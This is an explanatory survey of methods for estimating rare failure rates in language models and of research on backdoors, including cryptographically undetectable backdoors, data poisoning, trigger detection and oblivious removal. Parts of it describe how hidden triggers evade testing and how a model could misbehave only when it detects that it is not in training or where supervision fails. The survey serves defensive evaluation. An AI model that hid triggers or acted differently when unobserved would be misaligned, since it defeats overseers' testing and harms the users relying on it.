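Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is about a joint account whose other holder has died, and the chatbot leaks in 10% of these conversations and in no others. Its failure mass is one in a million. If the engineers test only conversations of this kind, each one is 100,000 times as common in the test as in real traffic, so they weight each leak by 1/100,000. In 900 conversations they find about 90 leaks, which gives an estimate of 90/900 × 1/100,000, or one in a million. The number of leaks typically varies by about nine from one such test to another, so the relative error is 10%. Random sampling would need 100 million conversations to get the same relative error.

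This is an ideal case because all the leaks have the same, known weight. If the weights vary widely, a single leak with a large weight can determine most of the estimate. The weights may also be uncertain. A bank with a million logged conversations would find only about ten on this topic, so its estimate of the topic's share would be off by about a third.

### When the proposal misses a cluster

Now suppose the chatbot also leaks when a customer pastes in a solicitor's letter, and these leaks have a total probability of nine in a million, which brings the true failure rate to ten in a million. The engineers don't know about this second cluster, and none of their test conversations contains such a letter. They still find about 90 leaks and report a rate of one in a million, with a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 1.2 in a million.

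The estimate is a tenth of the true value. The interval is narrow because it reflects only how much the result would vary if the engineers repeated the same test. Running more conversations of the same kind would narrow it further.

Adding some ordinary traffic to the proposal helps little. Suppose the engineers draw 10% of their 900 conversations from real traffic. The proposal can now produce every leak, so the estimate is correct on average. But 90 ordinary conversations have less than a 0.1% chance of including a leak from the second cluster, so the engineers will almost always still report about one in a million. If a test does include one, that leak has a weight of 10 and raises the estimate to more than 1%, over 1,000 times the true value. The estimate is correct on average only because these rare overestimates offset the usual underestimates.

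### Splitting

Splitting breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. Engineers also call it subset simulation, a name from a 2001 paper by Au and Beck. It needs a score that rises as an input gets closer to causing a failure. For the bank, that score might be the probability that the chatbot's next words are another customer's account number.

With thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L₆, where a score of L₆ or more means a failure,

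Pr[failure] = Pr[score ≥ L₁] × Pr[score ≥ L₂ given score ≥ L₁] × … × Pr[score ≥ L₆ given score ≥ L₅].

If each factor is 10%, the product is one in a million. The tester estimates the factors one at a time:

1. Draw N inputs at random, and set the first threshold so that 10% of them reach it.
2. Discard the other inputs and copy the survivors until there are N again.
3. Change each copy in small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the threshold. The steps follow a rule that keeps the copies distributed like real inputs above the threshold.
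4. Set the next threshold and repeat until it reaches the failure level.

The relative variances of the factors add, so if the inputs at each stage were independent, the total would be 6 × 0.9/(0.1N), or 54/N. A 10% error would then require 5,400 inputs per stage and about 30,000 runs overall. In practice the copies resemble each other, so the tester needs more inputs than this.

Splitting helps little if the score doesn't rise towards failure. Suppose the chatbot leaks only when a message contains one particular reference number, and every other message has the same score. Then no surviving message is closer to failure than any other.

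The score can also favour the wrong cluster. Suppose only one in 1,000 of the conversations above the first threshold can develop into the heavier of two clusters. With 540 survivors, there is a 58% chance that none of them can, and the later stages will probably never reach that cluster.

Text is awkward to change in small steps. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) instead divides up the process of writing a reply. The method samples only from the original model, but periodically moves the budget to the unfinished replies that look most likely to end in failure. The paper reports more efficient and reliable estimates than with direct sampling, on safety-related tasks with both small and large models. The method still needs a way to recognise an unfinished reply that is heading for failure.

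### A benchmark with known answers

To check an estimate of how often a very rare event occurs, researchers need to know the true rate. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center found true rates by brute force. They used transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) with only one, two or four layers, which are small enough to run billions of times.

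The inputs were random strings of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Wu and Hilton drew each token independently from one of eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish text. The rare event was the model ranking a particular target token as the most likely to come next. After running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution, they chose 256 target tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method then had a budget of 65,536 runs. A random sample of that size would usually not contain the rare event.

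Two of the methods use importance sampling. The first treats each position in the string separately and makes a token more likely the more it raises the target's score on average. The second takes a random walk through complete strings, changing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the score together. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, which Wu and Hilton think are more sensitive to such combinations.

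A third method, quadratic logit decomposition, runs the model on random inputs instead of searching for inputs that produce the target. It records the model's activations, the internal numbers it uses to score possible next tokens. It splits each set of activations into two parts, then combines the first part from every input with the second part from every other. With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target, assuming that the two parts vary independently.

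Both importance sampling methods beat quadratic logit decomposition. It in turn beat a simple method that fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. Wu and Hilton measured the error of an estimate q, when the true rate is p, by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The penalty is 6.7 points for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 points for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero would receive an infinite penalty, so each method's estimates were first adjusted with a formula fitted to known true rates.

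Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would have these true rates in practice. Without the adjustment, the importance sampling methods often reported zero for the rarest tokens because their searches found no input that produced the target. The methods may therefore rank differently for an engineer who has to use the raw estimates.

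Parulekar and Liu also tried splitting on this benchmark, changing the activations instead of the text and scoring them by the target's lead over its closest rival. Splitting did better than quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, but quadratic logit decomposition did better when underestimates were penalised much more, because it tends to overestimate. Splitting may introduce its own error here because it draws activations from a fitted distribution, and some of them may not correspond to any real text.

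Even the rates treated as true are uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with a rate of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured rate has a relative standard error of about 48%. The benchmark is also much simpler than a test of the bank's chatbot. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer worried about a single token could filter it out, and that most worrying behaviour involves long replies or actions.

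### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces a harmful reply. After measuring this for perhaps 1,000 prompts, a developer can forecast the highest elicitation probability among 100,000 prompts.

Let e(n) be the level that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

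−log e(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten highest elicitation probabilities. The formula comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. It means that each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log e(n) by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is one half.

| Share of prompts | Elicitation probability they reach | Source |
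|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | forecast |

The forecasts are sensitive to the few measurements behind them. If the second value had been 1 in 100,000, the last forecast would have been about 1% instead of 10%.

In a single run, a developer can measure the probability of one specific reply, even when it is as low as one in 100 million, by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to the reply's tokens. But a harmful answer can be worded in many ways. To include them all, Jones and colleagues had to sample replies repeatedly, so they did this on a smaller scale.

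Their main experiment used four Claude models and requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the measured value. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts after a suitable transformation.

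Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide which of two models should write attack prompts on a fixed budget. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

All the prompts in these experiments came from the same distribution, and the forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the developer had tested. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, a later analysis of this method, finds that it tends to overestimate, which is the safer error. But it can underestimate if the tested prompts miss a rare type that often causes failures. Suppose one customer message in 50,000 is of a type that always causes a leak. A sample of 1,000 messages has a 98% chance of containing none of these, and the ten highest elicitation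 probabilities would then give no information about that type.

### Using a less safe version of the model

The engineers may also want to know how often the chatbot leaks in reply to one fixed message. Importance sampling is easier here because the probability of any reply is the product of its token probabilities. If the engineers have access to those, they can calculate the weights exactly, which they can't do for conversations from real traffic.

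Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used an unsafe version of the model as the proposal. They made it by activation steering, which shifts the model's activations in a direction that makes harmful replies more likely. They sampled replies from this version and weighted each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. On benchmarks of misuse and misalignment, they matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate failure rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 direct samples would have a 95% chance of containing no failures.

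Another approach samples whole replies by a random walk that is biased towards replies showing the rare behaviour. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (McAllister Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a general framework for estimating how likely rare events are and studying what they look like. It describes such work on language models as "still in its infancy".

Developers often already have a less safe version of a model, because they make models safer by training them further. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Aranguri and McGrath exaggerate the difference between two such versions to make rare behaviours common enough to observe. Pernice and Aranguri use a related method to estimate failure rates in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (2026). They mix the predictions of a model and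 a less safe variant in several proportions, measure the failure rate of each mixture, and extend the trend to the original model. On Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, they needed 30 times fewer samples than with direct sampling.

### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) reduce the number of outputs that someone has to judge in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They note that developers still tend to count failures directly. In one such evaluation, a version of OpenAI's o4-mini never misgraded in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, its true misgrading rate could still be as high as one in 930.

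Their main example is a version of the open model Qwen3-8B that they trained to write secure code for comparing two passwords or other secrets. The code should take the same time whatever the secrets are. An ordinary equality test counts as a failure, because an attacker can learn something about the secrets from how long it takes.

The first step is to amplify the failure. Let M be the model before this extra training and N the model after it. For each possible next token u, ALE calculates a new probability from

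log p_α(u) = log p_M(u) + α × (log p_M(u) − log p_N(u)) − constant,

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives N, and setting it to 0 gives M. Positive values go further in the same direction, undoing more than the training did.

Suppose the output is a single token, and that M chooses the insecure token 1% of the time and N chooses it 0.1% of the time. The failure rate then changes as follows.

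| α | −1 (model N) | 0 (model M) | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 51% |

At first each step multiplies the rate by about ten, but the curve flattens as the rate approaches 100%.

The second step is to find a value of α at which failures are common but the curve hasn't yet flattened. Other methods do this by judging outputs at several values. Reichherzer and colleagues instead generate a few outputs at each value and calculate how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of M, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of an output). If the amplification mainly makes failures more frequent, this divergence shows the rough shape of the failure curve without anyone judging an output. ALE chooses the largest α in the last range where the logarithm of the estimated failure rate rises steadily,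 which was α = 4.5 in the password example.

The third step is to generate and judge 1,024 new outputs at this value, α*. In the password example, 124 of them failed, or about 12%. ALE then needs the slope s of the log failure rate, which it gets from the same failures:

s = average over failing outputs y of the rate at which log p_α(y) changes with α.

This works because the failure rate P(α) is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs. Dividing the derivative of that sum by the sum itself gives a weighted average, in which each failing output counts in proportion to its probability. A random sample of failures has these weights automatically. The estimated failure rate at any other value β is

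P(α*) × e^((β − α*)s).

In the single-token example, measuring at α = 1 gives an estimate of 0.14% for model N, close to the true 0.1%. Measuring at α = 2 gives 1.7%, which is 17 times too high because the curve has begun to flatten.

The engineers can also use the same 1,024 outputs for importance sampling, which doesn't require a steady slope but counts only the kinds of failure that the amplified model produced. ALE reports the extrapolated estimate and uses importance sampling as a cross-check.

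### How accurate was ALE?

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE's estimates with direct counts for 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000. Of these, 29 were for short expressions like the password comparison, and 12 were for complete function bodies from CWEval, a benchmark of secure programming. ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of the 41.

The next table gives the median factor by which each method's estimate differed from the direct count. The last method uses judged outputs to choose how much to amplify.

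| Method | Error, short expressions | Outputs judged | Error, function bodies | Outputs judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE, extrapolation | 1.36 | 14,300 | 1.39 | 7,200 |
| Importance sampling on ALE's outputs | 1.35 | 14,300 | 1.30 | 7,200 |
| Importance sampling with a judged pilot | 1.19 | 56,100 | 1.42 | 20,700 |

ALE mainly reduces the number of outputs that need judging. This is a real advantage if people do the judging, but a small one if a program can do it with little compute. Including the outputs that nobody judged, ALE generated 50,200 for the short expressions, almost as many as the last method. Reichherzer and colleagues also tried fitting a line through four measured rates, as in Pernice and Aranguri's method, with the same number of judged outputs as ALE. The line's median error was a factor of 2.11, compared with 1.35 for ALE on the same targets.

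Some errors were much larger than the medians, and they had the same cause as the bank's missed cluster. In one encryption task, the amplified failures included none of the programs with which the trained model failed. Importance sampling gave an estimate about 77 times too low, and the upper end of its 95% interval was one-fiftieth of the direct count. ALE's extrapolation was only 31% too high. In a separate experiment with stronger amplification, one importance sampling estimate was 283 times too low because the new sample missed a single output that had supplied 99.1% of the estimate at a slightly lower setting.

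Extrapolation also failed in some cases, giving an estimate about eight times too low for one function body and five times too high for another. When the amplified model fails in different ways from the original, there is no general reason to expect the slope for one kind of failure to predict the frequency of another.

The meaning of an estimate also depends on what the judge counts as a failure. In a task about reading files safely, every failure counted by direct sampling for two of the trained models was a program that used the safe function but handled an error badly. Failing the benchmark's security test didn't show that an attacker could exploit these programs, so even an accurate estimate of their frequency doesn't measure how often the code is dangerous.

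ALE gives no estimate if more than half of the amplified outputs fail. Reichherzer and colleagues added this rule after collecting the direct counts for a task in which ALE would otherwise have overestimated two rates by factors of 10.8 and 71, so a test on new tasks would better show how well the rule works. All the experiments used Qwen3-8B, fixed prompts and short pieces of code.

To use ALE, the bank would need the token probabilities of both versions of its model, which many companies that sell model access don't provide. ALE also works only if the extra training made the failure rarer. If the training had no effect on a particular kind of leak, reversing it wouldn't make that leak more common.

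### Estimates, bounds and searches

None of these methods gives an upper limit on the failure mass that holds regardless of where the failures are. The table lists each method's assumptions and the rarest events for which its paper reports a comparison with direct measurement.

| Method | Main assumption | Rarest events checked |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over inputs (Wu and Hilton) | The search reaches every important group of failing inputs | About 1 in a billion, in tiny models |
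| Quadratic logit decomposition (Wu and Hilton) | Two parts of the activations vary independently | About 1 in a billion, in tiny models |
| Splitting in activations (Parulekar and Liu) | The score leads to the failures, and the fitted activations are realistic | About 1 in a billion, in tiny models |
| Forecasting from prompts (Jones and colleagues) | The tested prompts show how risk grows among the worst prompts | The worst of 90,000 prompts |
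| Unsafe version as proposal (Angell and colleagues) | The unsafe version produces every important kind of failure | About 1 in 10,000 |
| ALE (Reichherzer and colleagues) | The log failure rate changes steadily with α | A few in 100,000 |

Red-teamers, who try to make a system fail, often search for failures without estimating how common they are. Finding none doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate. Random sampling does, because the chance of missing every failure depends on the failures' total probability, not on which conversations they occur in. A fixed list of test conversations, even a million cleverly chosen ones, gives no such limit, because a chatbot could pass them all and still leak in every other conversation.

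A limit is still possible if the search draws its inputs independently from a known distribution Q. Let D be the distribution of real traffic, and let ρ be the largest value of D(x)/Q(x). After n draws without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the probability of failure in real traffic is about 3ρ/n. But ρ is at least 1, because D and Q each sum to 1 and so D can't be smaller than Q everywhere. The limit is therefore never tighter than the 3/n from ordinary random sampling. To get a tighter one, the engineers have to assume something about where the failures are.

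Finding a failure doesn't show how common it is. Jones and colleagues point out that an optimised search can find behaviour too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss more common behaviour by searching in the wrong place or getting stuck. A search method can also estimate how common failures are if engineers can calculate importance weights for the inputs it produces. Wu and Hilton did this with an algorithm for finding jailbreaks, which they used as the random walk in their second importance sampling method.

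### Estimating without sampling

Sometimes a probability is easy to calculate even though nobody can find an example of the event. Wu and Hilton mention a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would give an estimate of zero. But if the codes behave like random strings, the probability of any given one is 1 in 2^256.

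Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) proposes estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour without having to find an input that causes it. Such a method might detect failures that no search can find. This would be useful because, according to *Probabilistic Methods*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, an AI system trying to evade supervision might misbehave only in the very rare cases where supervision is bound to fail. Developers could also train a model to lower the estimated probability. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to training on the failures found, which developers already do. Wu and Hilton hope that methods that don't search for failures will offer new ways to prevent them.

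Suppose a network outputs a single number that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that any value above 4.75 is a failure. We can calculate that the failure probability is one in a million without running the network. But if the standard deviation is actually 1.1, the probability is almost eight in a million. Small errors in describing the distribution can cause large errors in its tail, and the outputs of real networks don't follow an exact normal distribution.

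ARC's researchers have since made progress on a restricted version of the problem. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network. Its algorithms calculate how the mean, the variance and finer details of the distribution's shape change from layer to layer. According to Parulekar and Liu, these algorithms can beat random sampling, including for some rare events. The results cover wide networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs, so they don't cover the bank's chatbot, whose weights come from training and whose customers' messages follow a distribution that nobody has a formula for.

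## Failures placed where a tester will not look

Random sampling can bound the total probability of failure, wherever the failures are. That bound gives little protection against someone who can make a system fail only on inputs that hardly ever occur, and then supply those inputs. Suppose a contractor builds the bank's chatbot and secretly makes it reveal any customer's data to whoever types a certain password. The probability of failure in ordinary traffic is practically zero, so random tests should pass the chatbot, even though the contractor can make it leak data at any time.

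Failures can also do far more harm when a model controls where they occur than when they occur at random. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discusses proofs that a training method will make a system behave correctly in a fraction 1 − ε of cases. Learning theory usually treats the remaining cases as a random selection. The team says the worst situation for safety is one in which an advanced model controls which cases those are.

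Suppose an AI agent at the bank handles a million payments with an average value of £500, including 100 payments of £1 million each, and it misdirects one payment in 10,000. If the 100 misdirected payments are a random selection, the expected loss is £50,000. If they are the £1 million payments, the loss is £100 million, although the failure rate is the same.

### A needle in the input space

Suppose the contractor's password is one of N equally likely strings, and the chatbot behaves perfectly on every other input. A tester who makes q queries has at most a q/N chance of finding the password.

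Choosing each query based on earlier replies doesn't improve the tester's chances. Until the tester guesses the password, every reply is exactly what a harmless chatbot would give, so the tester learns only that the strings already tried are wrong. The tester would do just as well writing down q strings in advance, and the chance that the password is among them is at most q/N.

If the password consists of 128 random bits, N is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A trillion queries would have about a 3 in 10²⁷ chance of finding it. A tester who had made a billion queries a second since the Big Bang would have about a one in a trillion chance of having found it.

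The rule for carrying a result from the test distribution to deployment doesn't help either. If the tester draws strings uniformly and one real conversation in a million contains the password, that input is more than 10³² times as likely in deployment as in the test. The resulting bound on the deployment failure rate is far above 100%, so it is uninformative.

The needle argument assumes that the tester knows nothing about the password and sees only the chatbot's replies. If the password were a single English word, the tester could find it by trying every word in a dictionary. A tester who can read the chatbot's code might also notice that the code compares each message with something. The next question is whether an attacker can hide a backdoor even from such a tester.

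### Undetectable backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden change to a model that makes it behave differently on certain inputs, called triggers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on a random sample of applications. But the company could secretly sell customers small changes to their applications that guarantee approval, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

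Their first theorem covers testers who can only query the model. It assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Much of modern cryptography depends on this assumption. The theorem applies to any training procedure:

- Anyone with a secret key can change any input slightly so that the model gives the output they want.
- Without the key, no efficient algorithm that can query both the original model and the backdoored one can find a single input on which they differ.

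"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The needle example had only one trigger, but here every input has a trigger close to it. Even so, unless the cryptography is broken, no efficient test that relies only on the model's outputs can find any of them, whether it uses random samples, reworded prompts or a guided search.

In this theorem, someone who reads the model's weights might see that something has been added, but finding an input that activates the backdoor would still be infeasible.

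A second theorem covers testers who see everything, including the weights and the training data. For a simple type of network trained by a method called random Fourier features, no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored network from an honestly trained one, assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. The attacker uses the prescribed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. A client who wants to rule out this attack by checking the training process therefore also has to check or supply those numbers.

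With this second backdoor, anyone who sees one input before and after the change can work out the key and use it on other inputs. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training method could avoid this weakness and also be undetectable to someone who sees the weights. Later work, including *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), extends the study of such backdoors to deep networks.

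Training the model a little further may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method. A client who tried to train the backdoor away would see that the training had no effect, which might arouse suspicion.

### Backdoors installed through training data

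Attackers don't always control the whole training process. In data poisoning, they only add examples to the training data, such as messages that contain a trigger, each paired with a harmful reply. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that defenders have a better chance against these attackers than against those who control the whole process.

Let V be the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. Suppose the training process learns about V only through the labels on poisoned examples, and these examples come from the same distribution on which the attacker wants the backdoor to work. If training succeeds, the model reacts to new triggers and ignores other inputs, so it has learned V from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same process and get a close approximation of V.

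An attacker therefore can't use poisoning to install a rule that is too hard for anyone to learn. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together as the number of examples grew. When recovering the key was as hard as solving a standard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

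This result is compatible with the undetectable backdoors of 2022, because the attackers there put information into the model through the random numbers or the weights. It also offers little help to a tester before release, because the defender needs examples of triggers and a tester who has never seen the backdoor work has none. It is more useful after an incident, when the bank may have logs of the messages that caused leaks and wants to block similar ones.

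### Judging one input at a time

A defender may not need to find triggers in advance. It could be enough to recognise one when it arrives, so that the bank can withhold the reply. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this easier task as a game about functions with two possible outputs:

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution D and an original function f from a known class.
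2. Someone draws the trigger x* at random from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a random input, or f* with the trigger x*. The defender can examine the whole function and draw more inputs from D, then has to say which case it is.

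A defender who guesses wins half the time. The class is defendable if some strategy lets the defender win almost always, even against an attacker who knows it.

The order of the first two steps matters. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input. If the attacker knew x* before choosing f, they could choose an f that outputs 1 on x* and an f* that outputs 1 on another random input. In both cases the defender would see a function that outputs 1 on a single random input, and an input on which it almost certainly outputs 0, so removing an old backdoor would look the same as adding a new one.

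With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on how flexible the class is, as measured by its VC dimension d. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best defender's chance of losing is within a constant factor of d × ε, until it reaches the 50% of a pure guess. Defence is therefore reliable only when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

An example shows why a larger ε defeats the defender. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely inputs and the class can produce every pattern of outputs on them, so d is at least 1,000. The attacker chooses f as a random pattern and flips its output on the trigger, which is one input in 1,000. The result is still a random pattern, so the defender cannot tell whether an output was flipped.

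When ε is small enough, the defender can predict what the original function would have output on the suspicious input. The defender draws about 1/(5ε) inputs from D, runs the received function on them, and uses a learning algorithm to make the prediction from the results. A sample of this size has at most about a one in five chance of containing an input on which the attacker changed the function's output. The defender repeats this with new samples and rejects the suspicious input if most predictions disagree with the received function's output on it.

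Christiano and colleagues prove that, with enough repeats, the defender's chance of losing is at most about 15 × d × ε, where d is the VC dimension of the class and ε is the share of inputs the attacker changes. For the fee quotes that were wrong in a single range of amounts, d is 2, so if the attacker changes one quote in 100,000, the defender loses at most about 0.03% of the time. If d is a million, the bound falls below 1% only if the attacker changes fewer than about one input in 1.5 billion.

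Rarer backdoors are harder to find by sampling but easier to recognise in this game, because the defender's samples are less likely to include a changed input, so the two methods could complement each other for simple classes. Large neural networks can fit very many arbitrary patterns, so for them the bound would be useful only against extremely rare triggers.

### Defence and learning

The general strategy takes exponential time. But if the class has an efficient learning algorithm, the defender can use it to make the predictions, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable.

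Christiano and colleagues also show that no efficient defence works for all polynomial-size circuits, which can represent practically any program that runs in reasonable time, if one-way functions exist and programs can be obfuscated. Obfuscating a program means scrambling it so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs was the original. Under these assumptions, the attacker can hide the change on x* so well that even a defender with the code and the trigger does hardly better than guessing.

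Defence is sometimes much faster than learning, as with decision trees when all inputs are equally likely. A decision tree runs a series of yes-or-no checks on the input and gives the output at the leaf it reaches. The defender only needs to count the checks the tree runs on the suspicious input, and reject it if there are too many.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the defender rejects after more than 20 questions. A random input reaches a given leaf more than 20 questions deep with probability below 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Since there are at most 1,000 such leaves, the input reaches any of these leaves with probability below 0.1%, so false alarms are rare.

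If a trigger reaches a leaf after at most 20 questions in both the original tree and the backdoored one, the two trees together check at most 40 of its bits. Every input with the same values for those bits reaches the same two leaves, so the trees give different outputs on at least one in 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) of all inputs. If the attacker may change only a smaller fraction than that, the trigger must reach a leaf more than 20 questions deep in at least one tree. The trigger was drawn at random, so it rarely does this in the original tree, and the defender almost always catches it in the backdoored one.

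This defence involves examining how the function reaches its answer and needs no samples. But it doesn't show that decision trees are harder to learn than to defend in the sense Christiano and colleagues want. Efficient algorithms can learn decision trees if allowed to make queries, and as far as Christiano and colleagues are aware, it is unknown whether random samples are enough.

They have an artificial class, built from random functions, that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. They don't know of a natural one. Their candidate is the class of circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, which is hard to learn under a standard cryptographic assumption. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of UK AISI's research agenda, calls the search for a natural class of this kind a central theoretical challenge. Finding one would mean that defenders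 could sometimes protect systems whose behaviour they cannot efficiently learn.

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates when it detects signs of training and stops when those signs are missing. They acknowledge that the analogy is flawed, because the attacker in the game has to cope with a random trigger, while nothing forces such a system to misbehave on randomly chosen inputs. A defence that relies on learning may also fail, because a similar learning process produced the misbehaviour. They are more hopeful about methods that, like the one for decision trees, examine how the system reaches its output.

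### Correcting answers without finding the errors

If the correct answers follow a known pattern, a user may be able to recover them without knowing which of the model's answers are wrong. The simplest case is a function on n-bit strings that is close to linear. A linear function ℓ satisfies ℓ(x + y) = ℓ(x) + ℓ(y) for all x and y, the same identity used in the linearity test.

Suppose an attacker supplies a function f that agrees with ℓ except on a share ε of inputs, which the attacker has chosen. A user who wants the correct value at x draws a random string r and computes

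f(x + r) − f(r).

The string r is equally likely to be any input. So is x + r, because adding a fixed x only rearranges the strings. Each of the two queries therefore lands on a wrong value with probability ε, and the chance that at least one does is at most 2ε. If both values are right, the result is

ℓ(x + r) − ℓ(r) = ℓ(x).

The user therefore gets the right answer with probability at least 1 − 2ε on every x, including an x that the attacker has corrupted. The attacker had to choose which values to corrupt before the user drew r, and could corrupt at most a fraction ε of all values.

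With ε at 0.01, a single attempt is wrong at most 2% of the time. If the user makes five attempts and takes the majority answer, at least three must go wrong for the answer to be wrong. The probability of this is at most

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵,

or about 8 in 100,000. With eleven attempts, which take 22 queries, it falls to about 3 in 100 million.

Property testing can show that f is close to linear on average, and self-correction then gives a guarantee for each input. But the attacker might supply the wrong linear function, which would pass the linearity test, so the user also needs some correct answers at random inputs to check that f is usually right.

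### Removing backdoors without detecting them

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) applies this idea to backdoors. It compares the approach to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. The methods use only the model's outputs and work even when detecting the backdoor is infeasible. The model can be malicious as long as it is accurate on average, which the user can check with a random sample. The main assumption is that the correct answers are close to one of three kinds of function.

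The simple formula fails for linear functions of real numbers because inputs usually have limits. If a lender's model accepts incomes between £0 and £1 million, the shifted point may lie outside that range. Even within the range, it may be more likely to fall in some places than others, and the attacker could put errors in the likelier places.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead draw two random points on a straight line with x. Each point, taken by itself, is equally likely to be anywhere in the allowed region. Two values determine a linear function on a line, so the user can calculate the value at x from the values at the two points. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of occasional bad points.

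The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of features n, and the method needs correctly labelled examples only to check the model's accuracy. However, small errors grow when the line is extended. To guarantee an answer within one point of the correct one, the basic method requires most of the model's answers to be accurate to within 1/(20n) of a point, or 1/400 of a point for 20 features. A second version tolerates larger errors if the noise in the correct answers is harmless.

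For a polynomial of degree k, the method uses k + 1 points on a line. Errors can grow much faster. With 20 features and degree 2, the proof requires the error in most of the model's answers to be at most about one 160-millionth of the final error. Some growth is unavoidable when trying to recover the true polynomial, because two polynomials can be almost equal at nearly every point and still differ by 1 at the point in question.

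**Fourier-heavy functions** are functions of n bits that can be written as a sum of linear functions (with outputs 1 and −1) in which no term has a very small coefficient. They include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few bits. If the model is close to such a function, an algorithm can query the model and use its Fourier coefficients to find which terms matter, whatever errors the attacker has inserted. The user then discards the model and estimates the coefficients of those terms from fresh, correctly labelled examples. The attacker has essentially no influence on the result, and for some of these functions the process is faster than any known way of learning from random examples alone.

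Ordinary language tasks seem to lack the structure these methods need. The bank would have to infer the right reply to one customer from the chatbot's replies in randomly chosen conversations with other customers. Nothing like the equation for linear functions connects the right reply to a mortgage question with the right reply to a complaint about a lost card. Many replies may also be acceptable, so there isn't a single correct function to recover.

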